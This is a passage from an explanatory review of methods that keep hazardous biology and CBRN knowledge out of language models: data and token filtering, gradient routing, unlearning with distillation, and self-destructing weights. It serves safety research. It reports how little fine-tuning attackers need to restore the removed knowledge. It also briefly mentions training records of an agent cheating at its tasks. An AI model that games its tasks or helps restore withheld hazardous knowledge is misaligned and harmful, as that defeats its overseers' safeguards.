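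They suggest two explanations. Even nonsense about biology may have made the models more familiar with biological language, which could help them guess the right answer from its wording. The rewriting also treated each paper separately, so the errors in one were unrelated to those in another, and the models may never have formed a consistent false picture. If the second explanation is right, training on documents that repeat the same mistakes could still work, but someone would have to design them carefully. Filtering alone was simpler and worked at least as well.

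### Anthropic's experiment

Also in August 2025, a group at Anthropic published a similar experiment on a broader subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The one that needed the least compute searched documents for names on a list. Another used a "canary" model trained on harmful text and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The two most accurate were a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

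They rated most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R), with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small model. They also tried a two-step version that added the prompted classifier.

Although Claude had done best on the test documents, the two-step version failed: the model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about CBRN weapons than one trained with no filter. This is probably because the test documents were artificial. The researchers had no labelled web pages, so they had language models write answers to harmful and harmless exam questions, and real pages look quite different. The precision figures for the keyword list have the same problem, except that here the researchers trained models on the filtered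 data and could see the consequences.

For the main result, Chen and colleagues used the small classifier alone. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over chance went from 8.7 points to 5.8:

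(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

This is the 33% reduction the paper reports. Scores in general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisier. The paper gives full figures for one threshold, selected from several that were tried, so the result may make the method look slightly better than it is.

On the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the lead over chance on the full biology benchmark by 46%, from 27.8 points to 14.9. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and filters all differ. Without filtering, the Anthropic model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by more than that. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report how much data they removed. Their experiment shows that filtering reduced what the model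 learned, but not how long the reduction would last under fine-tuning, which they left for later work.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use some basic data filtering for safety, but there is little public evidence of this. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found vague statements about filtering from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most such statements appear in model cards or system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests.

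OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, is one of the clearer cases of pretraining data filtering. The model card, *gpt-oss*, reports that OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the CBRN filters it had already built for GPT-4o, a closed model. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

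The card names a domain and gives one number, which is more than most developers offer. But halving a dataset is much milder than removing the dangerous part of it, since the model still trains on the other half. The card also omits the filter's error rates and any comparison with an unfiltered model, so it is hard for an outsider to know how much the filter achieved.

Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, blames companies' silence on competition and fear of copyright claims. They "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," she told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She added that they can afford experiments that most universities and non-profits can't. Her team did its pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract.

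Later documents are no more specific. The *Claude Fable 5* system card from Anthropic (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, and the classification could target weapons, spam or poor writing. The card also covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first gave only to vetted partners. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The public and restricted models therefore differ only at inference time, whatever Anthropic left out of the training data.

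Anthropic may have done more with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model is weaker at offensive hacking and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". This could equally mean that Anthropic filtered documents or that it skipped certain exercises in later training. Anthropic also published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model, which records when it went on the European Union's market. Regulators could use a standard document of this kind to ask every developer what it filtered out, how much, and how it checked.

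Filtering matters most for open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of 501 billion parameters. The company filtered the model's data for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, but left filters for specific harms to the future. It relies instead on training after pretraining, and reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning has usually removed such safeguards quickly. Beam is also more than seventy times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models and was trained on over forty times as much text, so a developer who copied their filter would be using it at a scale far beyond any published test.

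Developers of biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have filtered their data much more precisely. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. This was probably easier than filtering text, because sequence databases usually record which organism each entry came from, while a web page about viruses has no such label.

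## Removing individual tokens, and what happens as models grow

A filter that works on whole documents must either delete harmless passages along with unwanted ones or keep both. A model can learn a lot from the unwanted passages that remain. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, learned some French from passages left in its English training documents.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, a few of which quoted a line or two of French. On one page, the writer admits that he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not an idiot. The whole corpus was 40 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and Radford and colleagues found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 could still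 manage basic French when its prompt contained some examples.

A document filter could have kept French out only by deleting every English page that quoted any. Rathi and Radford found that medical content is scattered through educational web pages in much the same way. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so they tried filtering individual tokens instead.

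### Labelling the tokens

No large body of text had every word marked as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activations of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a mention of health.

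The dictionary had about 16,000 features. A language model wrote a short description of each, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 left. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average activation on it. They then labelled neighbouring tokens too if any medical feature was active on them at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This gives all of "insert the catheter" a medical label, not just "catheter". They chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain obvious mistakes.

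Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used one to label only a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the sample's tokens. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security, so they built it from two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left.

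The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. A classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their document filter, scored 0.812 on the same test. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford trained for comparison scored 0.941 on the easier task of labelling whole documents, but it made a worse filter.

### Two ways to remove a token

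Once the classifier has marked a token, the developer can mask its loss. The token still serves as context for later tokens, but the model is not trained to predict it. Alternatively, the developer can use what Rathi and Radford call removal, which replaces the token with a placeholder and masks the loss on the placeholder, so that the model never receives the original token.

Suppose a sentence reads "The nurse gave him amoxicillin and he went home." With masking, the model still sees "amoxicillin" and can use it to predict the rest of the sentence, so it may learn something about what the word means. With removal, it learns nothing about the word, but it has to learn from a sentence with a missing word.

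### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare token filtering fairly with document filtering, they trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering did less damage to biology, the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

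The largest models were also tested on exam questions, partly because loss can make masking look more effective than it is, since masking acts on the loss directly. The filtered models scored near chance on the medical questions, which came from Indian entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects.

The models' free-text answers show the difference between the filters more clearly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food, while the model trained with masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model trained with removal, asked to tell a cold from Covid, explained that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Another language model graded the answers. The paper reports the results inconsistently, with token filtering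 making correct answers 10 times less frequent in the text but up to 20 times less frequent in a chart caption.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known result is that token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000 in the largest model, against about 30 for document filtering. The factor compares two amounts of computing:

slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b

C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model. C_b is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well.

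It is easier to picture this as a smaller model. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If D is 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given budget, then

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Compute grows with the square of the model's size, so the matching unfiltered model has N ÷ √slowdown parameters. For a model of 1.8 billion:

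- Document filtering: 1.8 billion ÷ √30 ≈ 330 million parameters
- Token removal: 1.8 billion ÷ √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

The 22 million figure is a problem because the smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters. Rathi and Radford write in their appendix that they interpolated along the curve of the unfiltered models, which would require unfiltered models both smaller and larger than 22 million parameters. Their list of model settings includes a model with 13 million parameters, but they mention that size only as the basis of a deliberately weak classifier. Unless they also used it as an unfiltered baseline, the 7,000-fold slowdown comes from extending the curve below the smallest model they measured. On the same assumptions, the largest slowdown they could have measured directly is about (1,816 ÷ 61)², or nearly 900-fold. It is therefore safer to claim a slowdown of more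 than about 900-fold, which is still a very large effect.

The measure also turns modest differences in loss into enormous differences in compute. Rathi and Radford model loss as proportional to C^−α, where α is a small number that describes how quickly more compute helps. It follows that

slowdown = (filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

when the two models had the same training compute. Take α = 0.05, purely for illustration. A filtered model whose loss is 19% higher then has a slowdown of about 30, and one whose loss is 56% higher has a slowdown of about 7,000. The formula also means that the slowdown can grow with model size even if the gap in loss stays exactly the same, because the unfiltered loss in the denominator keeps falling.

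### How quickly the knowledge comes back

An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model starts with one already trained on English and a fair amount of biology, so the 7,000 figure doesn't measure how much extra training the attacker needs. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate was fastest. They also tested RMU, the unlearning method from Li and colleagues, for comparison.

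At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Removal therefore took roughly nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, a real advantage but far smaller than the ratio of 7,000 to 30. The RMU model was by far the worst at medicine initially, with about three times the loss of the model trained with removal, but most of that gap disappeared within a couple of training steps. Performance at release is evidently a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

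Glarou and Jaggi (2026) come closest to a replication in *DETER*. They trained models on the same educational web text, and also withheld medicine and fine-tuned on PubMed. The table shows how many million tokens it took to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
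| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.16 |

Token removal outperforms document filtering at every size, but by much less than in the original. The ratio doesn't clearly grow with size either, because it barely changes between the two smaller sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi raised the share of tokens they removed from 15% to 20% for the largest model. Token removal also hurt biology more. In their largest models, it raised the loss on correct medical answers by 3.04, against 1.27 for document filtering, and on correct biology answers by 1.01, against 0.44. Both increases were somewhat over twice those from document filtering, so token removal offered no better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping biology.

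This suggests that the benefit of filtering tokens depends heavily on the settings, but it doesn't refute the original comparison. Glarou and Jaggi set the strength of the token filter to match their own method, which actively suppresses medicine during pretraining, and did not look for the filter's best trade-off. Their models were also smaller, and they pretrained only one of each kind.

Fine-tuning on 0.23 million tokens undid token removal in the largest model. That is worryingly little text, roughly the length of two novels and about 1/90,000 of what the model had read in pretraining. Part of this quick recovery may come from learning how PubMed papers are written, without learning much medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past this point, the token-filtered models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, so the loss on PubMed probably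 understates how much token filtering had achieved.

### How much labelling errors matter

Rathi and Radford tested how well their filter tolerated labeling errors by flipping some of its labels at random. Before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in twenty would raise that to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering substantially less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were bad.

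A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything that looks remotely medical. This deletes a lot of harmless text but a larger share of the medical text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, which used models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters separated medicine from other subjects better as the models grew, but they also made every model somewhat worse at everything.

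Token classifiers need less precise labels than one might expect. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, and classifiers trained on these crude labels made only slightly worse filters. In another test, they trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones. The strong token classifier outperformed the weak one that had labeled its data, but the strong document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart. This is encouraging for dangerous subjects, where experts can mark a few thousand papers as hazardous but are unlikely to label them word by word.

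Starting late is a costlier mistake. When they left the data unfiltered for the first 40% of training, filtering became about ten times less effective. (They also see an opportunity in this, since a developer could cheaply teach the missing subject late in training to a version for trusted users.)

### Whether the trend holds for the largest models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, and other groups have found the same over wider ranges of model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered text models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

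*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* extends the finding to protein sequences. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of the sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. From the smallest to the largest size, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. Much of the effect came from a single viral family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models performed best.

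The evidence on relearning is less consistent. As their models grew, Rathi and Radford needed a smaller share of the pretraining tokens to undo the filtering, while the protein researchers needed a larger share. One reason is that the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. If the number of tokens needed to relearn a subject stays fixed, its share of pretraining falls as pretraining gets longer. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this, since with document filtering the number needed fell slightly while pretraining grew ninefold. But in the protein models the number needed rose, and nobody has explained why proteins should differ from text.

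The dollar cost of relearning does rise with model size, because each fine-tuning step costs more, but it is still low. The most expensive recovery in the protein study used between $47 and $79 of computing time.

In all these experiments, filtered models kept improving on the withheld subject, only more slowly than unfiltered ones, so a large filtered model can still learn about it even if the slowdown grows with size. By the earlier formula, a filtered model of 500 billion parameters with a slowdown of 30 would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of about 91 billion, which could know a great deal of medicine. With a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent would be about 6 billion. The slowdown would probably be larger at that size if the trend continued. But safety depends on whether the model stays below a dangerous level, and a comparison with an unfiltered model doesn't show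 that.

The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford worry that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filtering misses, or from examples that a search tool retrieves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need ever more extensive filtering.

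The worry is plausible because larger models train on more data and so see more of the tokens a filter misses. If a filter lets through one token it should have removed in every 100,000 tokens of training data, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion tokens would see 360,000 of them. A 500-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see 100 million, and would learn more from each. So far the gap has widened because unfiltered models have gained even more from their extra data, but at some point they will have little left to learn about the subject, and filtered models could start to catch up. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer at length produces more text in which a monitoring system could detect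 it.

Labelling may become harder too. Rathi and Radford relied on models far more capable than the ones they were training, and frontier developers have no such models. Their classifier also identifies tokens about medicine, which aren't necessarily the tokens that make a model good at medicine. They suggest selecting data by its measured influence on the model's abilities instead.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an early test of a similar idea. Researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on particular behaviours, deleted the top 10%, and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than deleting documents at random. Knowledge learned in pretraining may be easier to trace than behaviour learned in fine-tuning, but so far there is much better evidence for filtering by subject.

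## Confining a domain to parameters that can be removed

A model still learns from any text that a filter misses. A developer can instead train on all the text but control where in the network the model stores the withheld domain. Labelled text from that domain changes only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero before release. If this works, it removes the model's knowledge of the domain, including much of what the model learned from unlabelled text.

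### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts some text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients (the parameter updates). Gradient routing multiplies the gradients at chosen points in the network by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it, so the developer can decide which text trains which parameters.

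Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers, routed tokens from these stories to the new neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

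They also tried to remove virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a little retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The method affected virology more than other subjects, but most of the initial increase in loss was probably general damage to the model.

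### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less damaging version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). A language model is a stack of similar blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network made of hidden units then processes each token separately. SGTM reserves some heads and hidden units in every block, along with the weights that connect them to the rest.

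The researchers treat each piece of text according to its label. They leave most of the harmless text unlabelled, as well as any text the classifier is unsure about.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as withheld | Whole network runs | Discard gradients outside the reserved part | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as retained | Reserved part set to zero | Normal | Everything else |
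| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Normal | Whole network |

One of their models had 64 million parameters and learned from stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the withheld domain. Each block had 32 attention heads and 2,048 hidden units, of which SGTM reserved one head and 64 units. This is 1/32 of each, or about 98,000 of the block's 3.1 million parameters. Training on one story of each kind works as follows:

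- **A labelled Spanish story** goes through all 32 heads and all 2,048 units. The training algorithm computes gradients for the whole block, then discards those outside the reserved head and 64 units. The model can use everything it knows to predict the story, but within the block only the reserved part learns from it.
- **A labelled English story** goes through the block with the reserved part set to zero, which leaves 31 heads and 1,984 units. Only these learn from the story, because the reserved part is inactive and gets no gradient. The model thus practises working without it.
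- **An unlabelled story** in either language uses and changes the whole block, as in ordinary training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved head and units to zero in all 12 blocks. The model already ran this way on the labelled English stories, so the deletion does much less harm than if it had never trained without them. Both languages still train the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

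SGTM differs from the original method mainly in where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of earlier layers. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones at the end. It also closes some paths by which withheld text could still change the rest of the network. In a later test on Wikipedia, the original method finished training at about the level that simple filtering had reached after 20% of training.

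### Why missed text drifts into the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved part of the network absorbs most of what the model learns from Spanish stories that the classifier misses, even though no mask applies to them. Labelled examples create features in the reserved part that are useful for the whole domain. When the model later trains on an unlabelled example from that domain, those features are already active and improve the prediction, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

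They saw a sign of this when they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. By contrast, they found no absorption in a rival method that sends each text only through the module for its labelled domain. This fits the explanation, because that method never sends unlabelled text through the reserved module, so the rest of the network has to learn it.

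Shilov and colleagues checked the idea by running a trained SGTM model on stories in both languages, without masks, and measuring the size of the gradients. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones in the reserved part, but the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the network. Size alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish ends up in the rest of the network, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too.

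In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) found further evidence when they used SGTM to separate biology from other subjects. The model's representations of medicine, chemistry and environmental science also drifted away from those of unrelated subjects, even though training treated all of these subjects as text to retain. They suspect this happened because articles in the neighbouring fields contain unlabelled biology.

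### How much missed text matters

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues moved increasing shares of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. They compared SGTM with filtering, which deleted the labelled Spanish stories and trained a model on the rest. The filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories were left unlabelled, while the SGTM model's improved much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. The SGTM model's English was somewhat worse, ending at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

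They also calculated what they call leakage. This is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to read to predict Spanish as well as the SGTM model, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model read. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model read 144 million such tokens and learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

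A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models had lower leakage than smaller ones. This is encouraging because larger models may learn more from what a filter misses. But the largest model tested was tiny, and Spanish and English have mostly different words. Hazardous and ordinary biology share most of their vocabulary, so leakage between them would probably be higher.

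### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and withheld biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article got only one topic, so articles classed as medicine could still contain plenty of biology.

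The study compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each method's performance. A higher figure means the model trained with that method knows less.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
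|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring fields than the strict filter did. It was the worst of the three methods on general knowledge, with a penalty that the paper gives as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filters' penalties are negative because their models used the same compute on less biology and more general text. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they withheld military history and warfare instead of biology.

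They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model that had gone through unlearning with RMU.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM and strict filtering both took seven times as much text to undo as RMU. SGTM's advantage over strict filtering is therefore that the model keeps more of its knowledge of neighbouring fields. Its small lead over weak filtering in resisting relearning may come from its poorer general knowledge. When the researchers stopped training a weak-filter model early to match SGTM's general knowledge, the two models took about the same time to relearn biology.

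An attacker would still need about two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the domain as the original corpus contained, which was about 137 million tokens. All these results are measurements of prediction loss, because the models were too small to test for hazardous knowledge.

In principle, a developer could also keep a copy of the model with nothing deleted for approved users, but in the standard setup that copy was bad at biology too. An ordinary model could have matched its biology performance with 85% less compute. Looser masks and a larger reserved part reduced this figure to 30%, but deletion then removed less of the model's biology ability (88% rather than 99% on the same measure).

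Training with SGTM may also make later unlearning less harmful. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, using SGTM for anywhere from none to all of the training steps. They left the reserved part in place and applied three unlearning methods. For the same increase in biology loss, two of the methods, including RMU, did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the models with the most SGTM training. The benefit was small with the third method.

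### Distilling a clean model from an unlearned one

SGTM has to start during pretraining, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose making the model unlearn the withheld domain, then using distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model (the teacher). Unlearning often leaves hidden knowledge in the teacher's parameters. A student that starts from random parameters can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it should not acquire most of that hidden knowledge.

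Researchers showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned a domain while still retaining knowledge of it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, with Korean as the domain to be removed. They then trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the model that had seen it before learned it much faster. A student with random starting parameters, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

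The same approach worked with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. In tests of up to 500 fine-tuning steps, the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. But distillation gives worse results when the teacher is poor. In an arithmetic experiment that withheld multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the withheld problems. Another unlearning method left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better with that teacher.

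Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the model the noise replaces, from none at α = 0 to all at α = 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes relearning harder but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute of retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

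The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.9 points, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original pretraining. A large developer could afford to train on much more text, but the cost might approach that of a second pretraining run.

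### Larger models

Roland and colleagues have since used gradient routing in much larger models, of up to 5 billion parameters, with a method called GRAM. They add a small module for each restricted subject to the feed-forward network in each block. The label on each training text determines which modules run and which parameters change. After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules. A single model trained this way behaved roughly like five models trained separately on filtered data. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in its production models and may never do so.

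Gradient routing may also apply to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes adding two small branches to each layer of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The training data includes records of an agent cheating at its tasks, and the researchers switch off one branch before deployment.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to existing models, without repeating their pretraining. The method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts and the router, while training on general text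 bypasses the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to reduce any hazardous knowledge that remains.

They tested three models on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science parts removed.

| Model | Original | REX, before → after | RMU alone, before → after |
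|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |

REX kept far more of its effect than RMU alone did, but moving the knowledge into new experts only partly explained the low initial scores. On Intern-S2, deleting the experts left the score at 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up lowered it to 29.6%.

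The comparison after fine-tuning also gives REX an advantage. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge as the model relearned it. A developer can do this during its own training, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the extra experts, and any hazardous knowledge they teach it goes into parameters that stay. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the released model would withstand an attacker.

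## Making a released model resist training on a domain

Gradient routing works only if the developer can delete the part of the network that holds the withheld domain. Other methods adjust the weights so that later training on that domain is slow, while fine-tuning for other purposes is little affected. Most of the early work, from 2022 to 2024, applied such methods to models that had already finished pretraining, and it has done poorly in later tests. A newer method makes the adjustment during pretraining and has had better results so far, though only on small models.

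### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues expected the weights of powerful models to become public eventually, whatever the access rules, and wanted a last line of defence in the weights themselves. They consider a self-destructing model successful if an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch than start from the released one. A defender can work towards this by increasing the data or compute the attacker needs.

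The obvious method is to train the model to do badly at the harmful task before releasing it. Henderson and colleagues found that this did not significantly raise the attacker's costs. A model can be bad at a task and still be only a few training steps away from being good at it. Their own method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, therefore judges a set of weights by how well an attacker does after some training. It has two nested loops:

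- In the inner loop, the defender plays the attacker, fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a number of steps.
- In the outer loop, the defender measures how well the copy learned the task, then changes the original weights so that the same attack would have gone worse. The defender also keeps training the model on the tasks it should still do well.

In simplified form, the outer loop minimises

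L_desired(θ) − λ · L_harmful(θ_k)

Here θ is the weights the defender will release, θ_k is those weights after k steps of simulated attack, and λ sets how much the defender cares about the attack. Because of the minus sign, the defender looks for weights that still give a high loss on the harmful task after the attacker has trained them.

Suppose, for example, that one set of weights has a loss of 6 on the harmful task at release, and ten attack steps reduce it to 1. Another set starts at 4, but the same attack reduces it only to 3. A defender who looks only at performance on release day would choose the first set. Training with the two loops would favour the second, which is safer because it remains worse at the harmful task after the attack.

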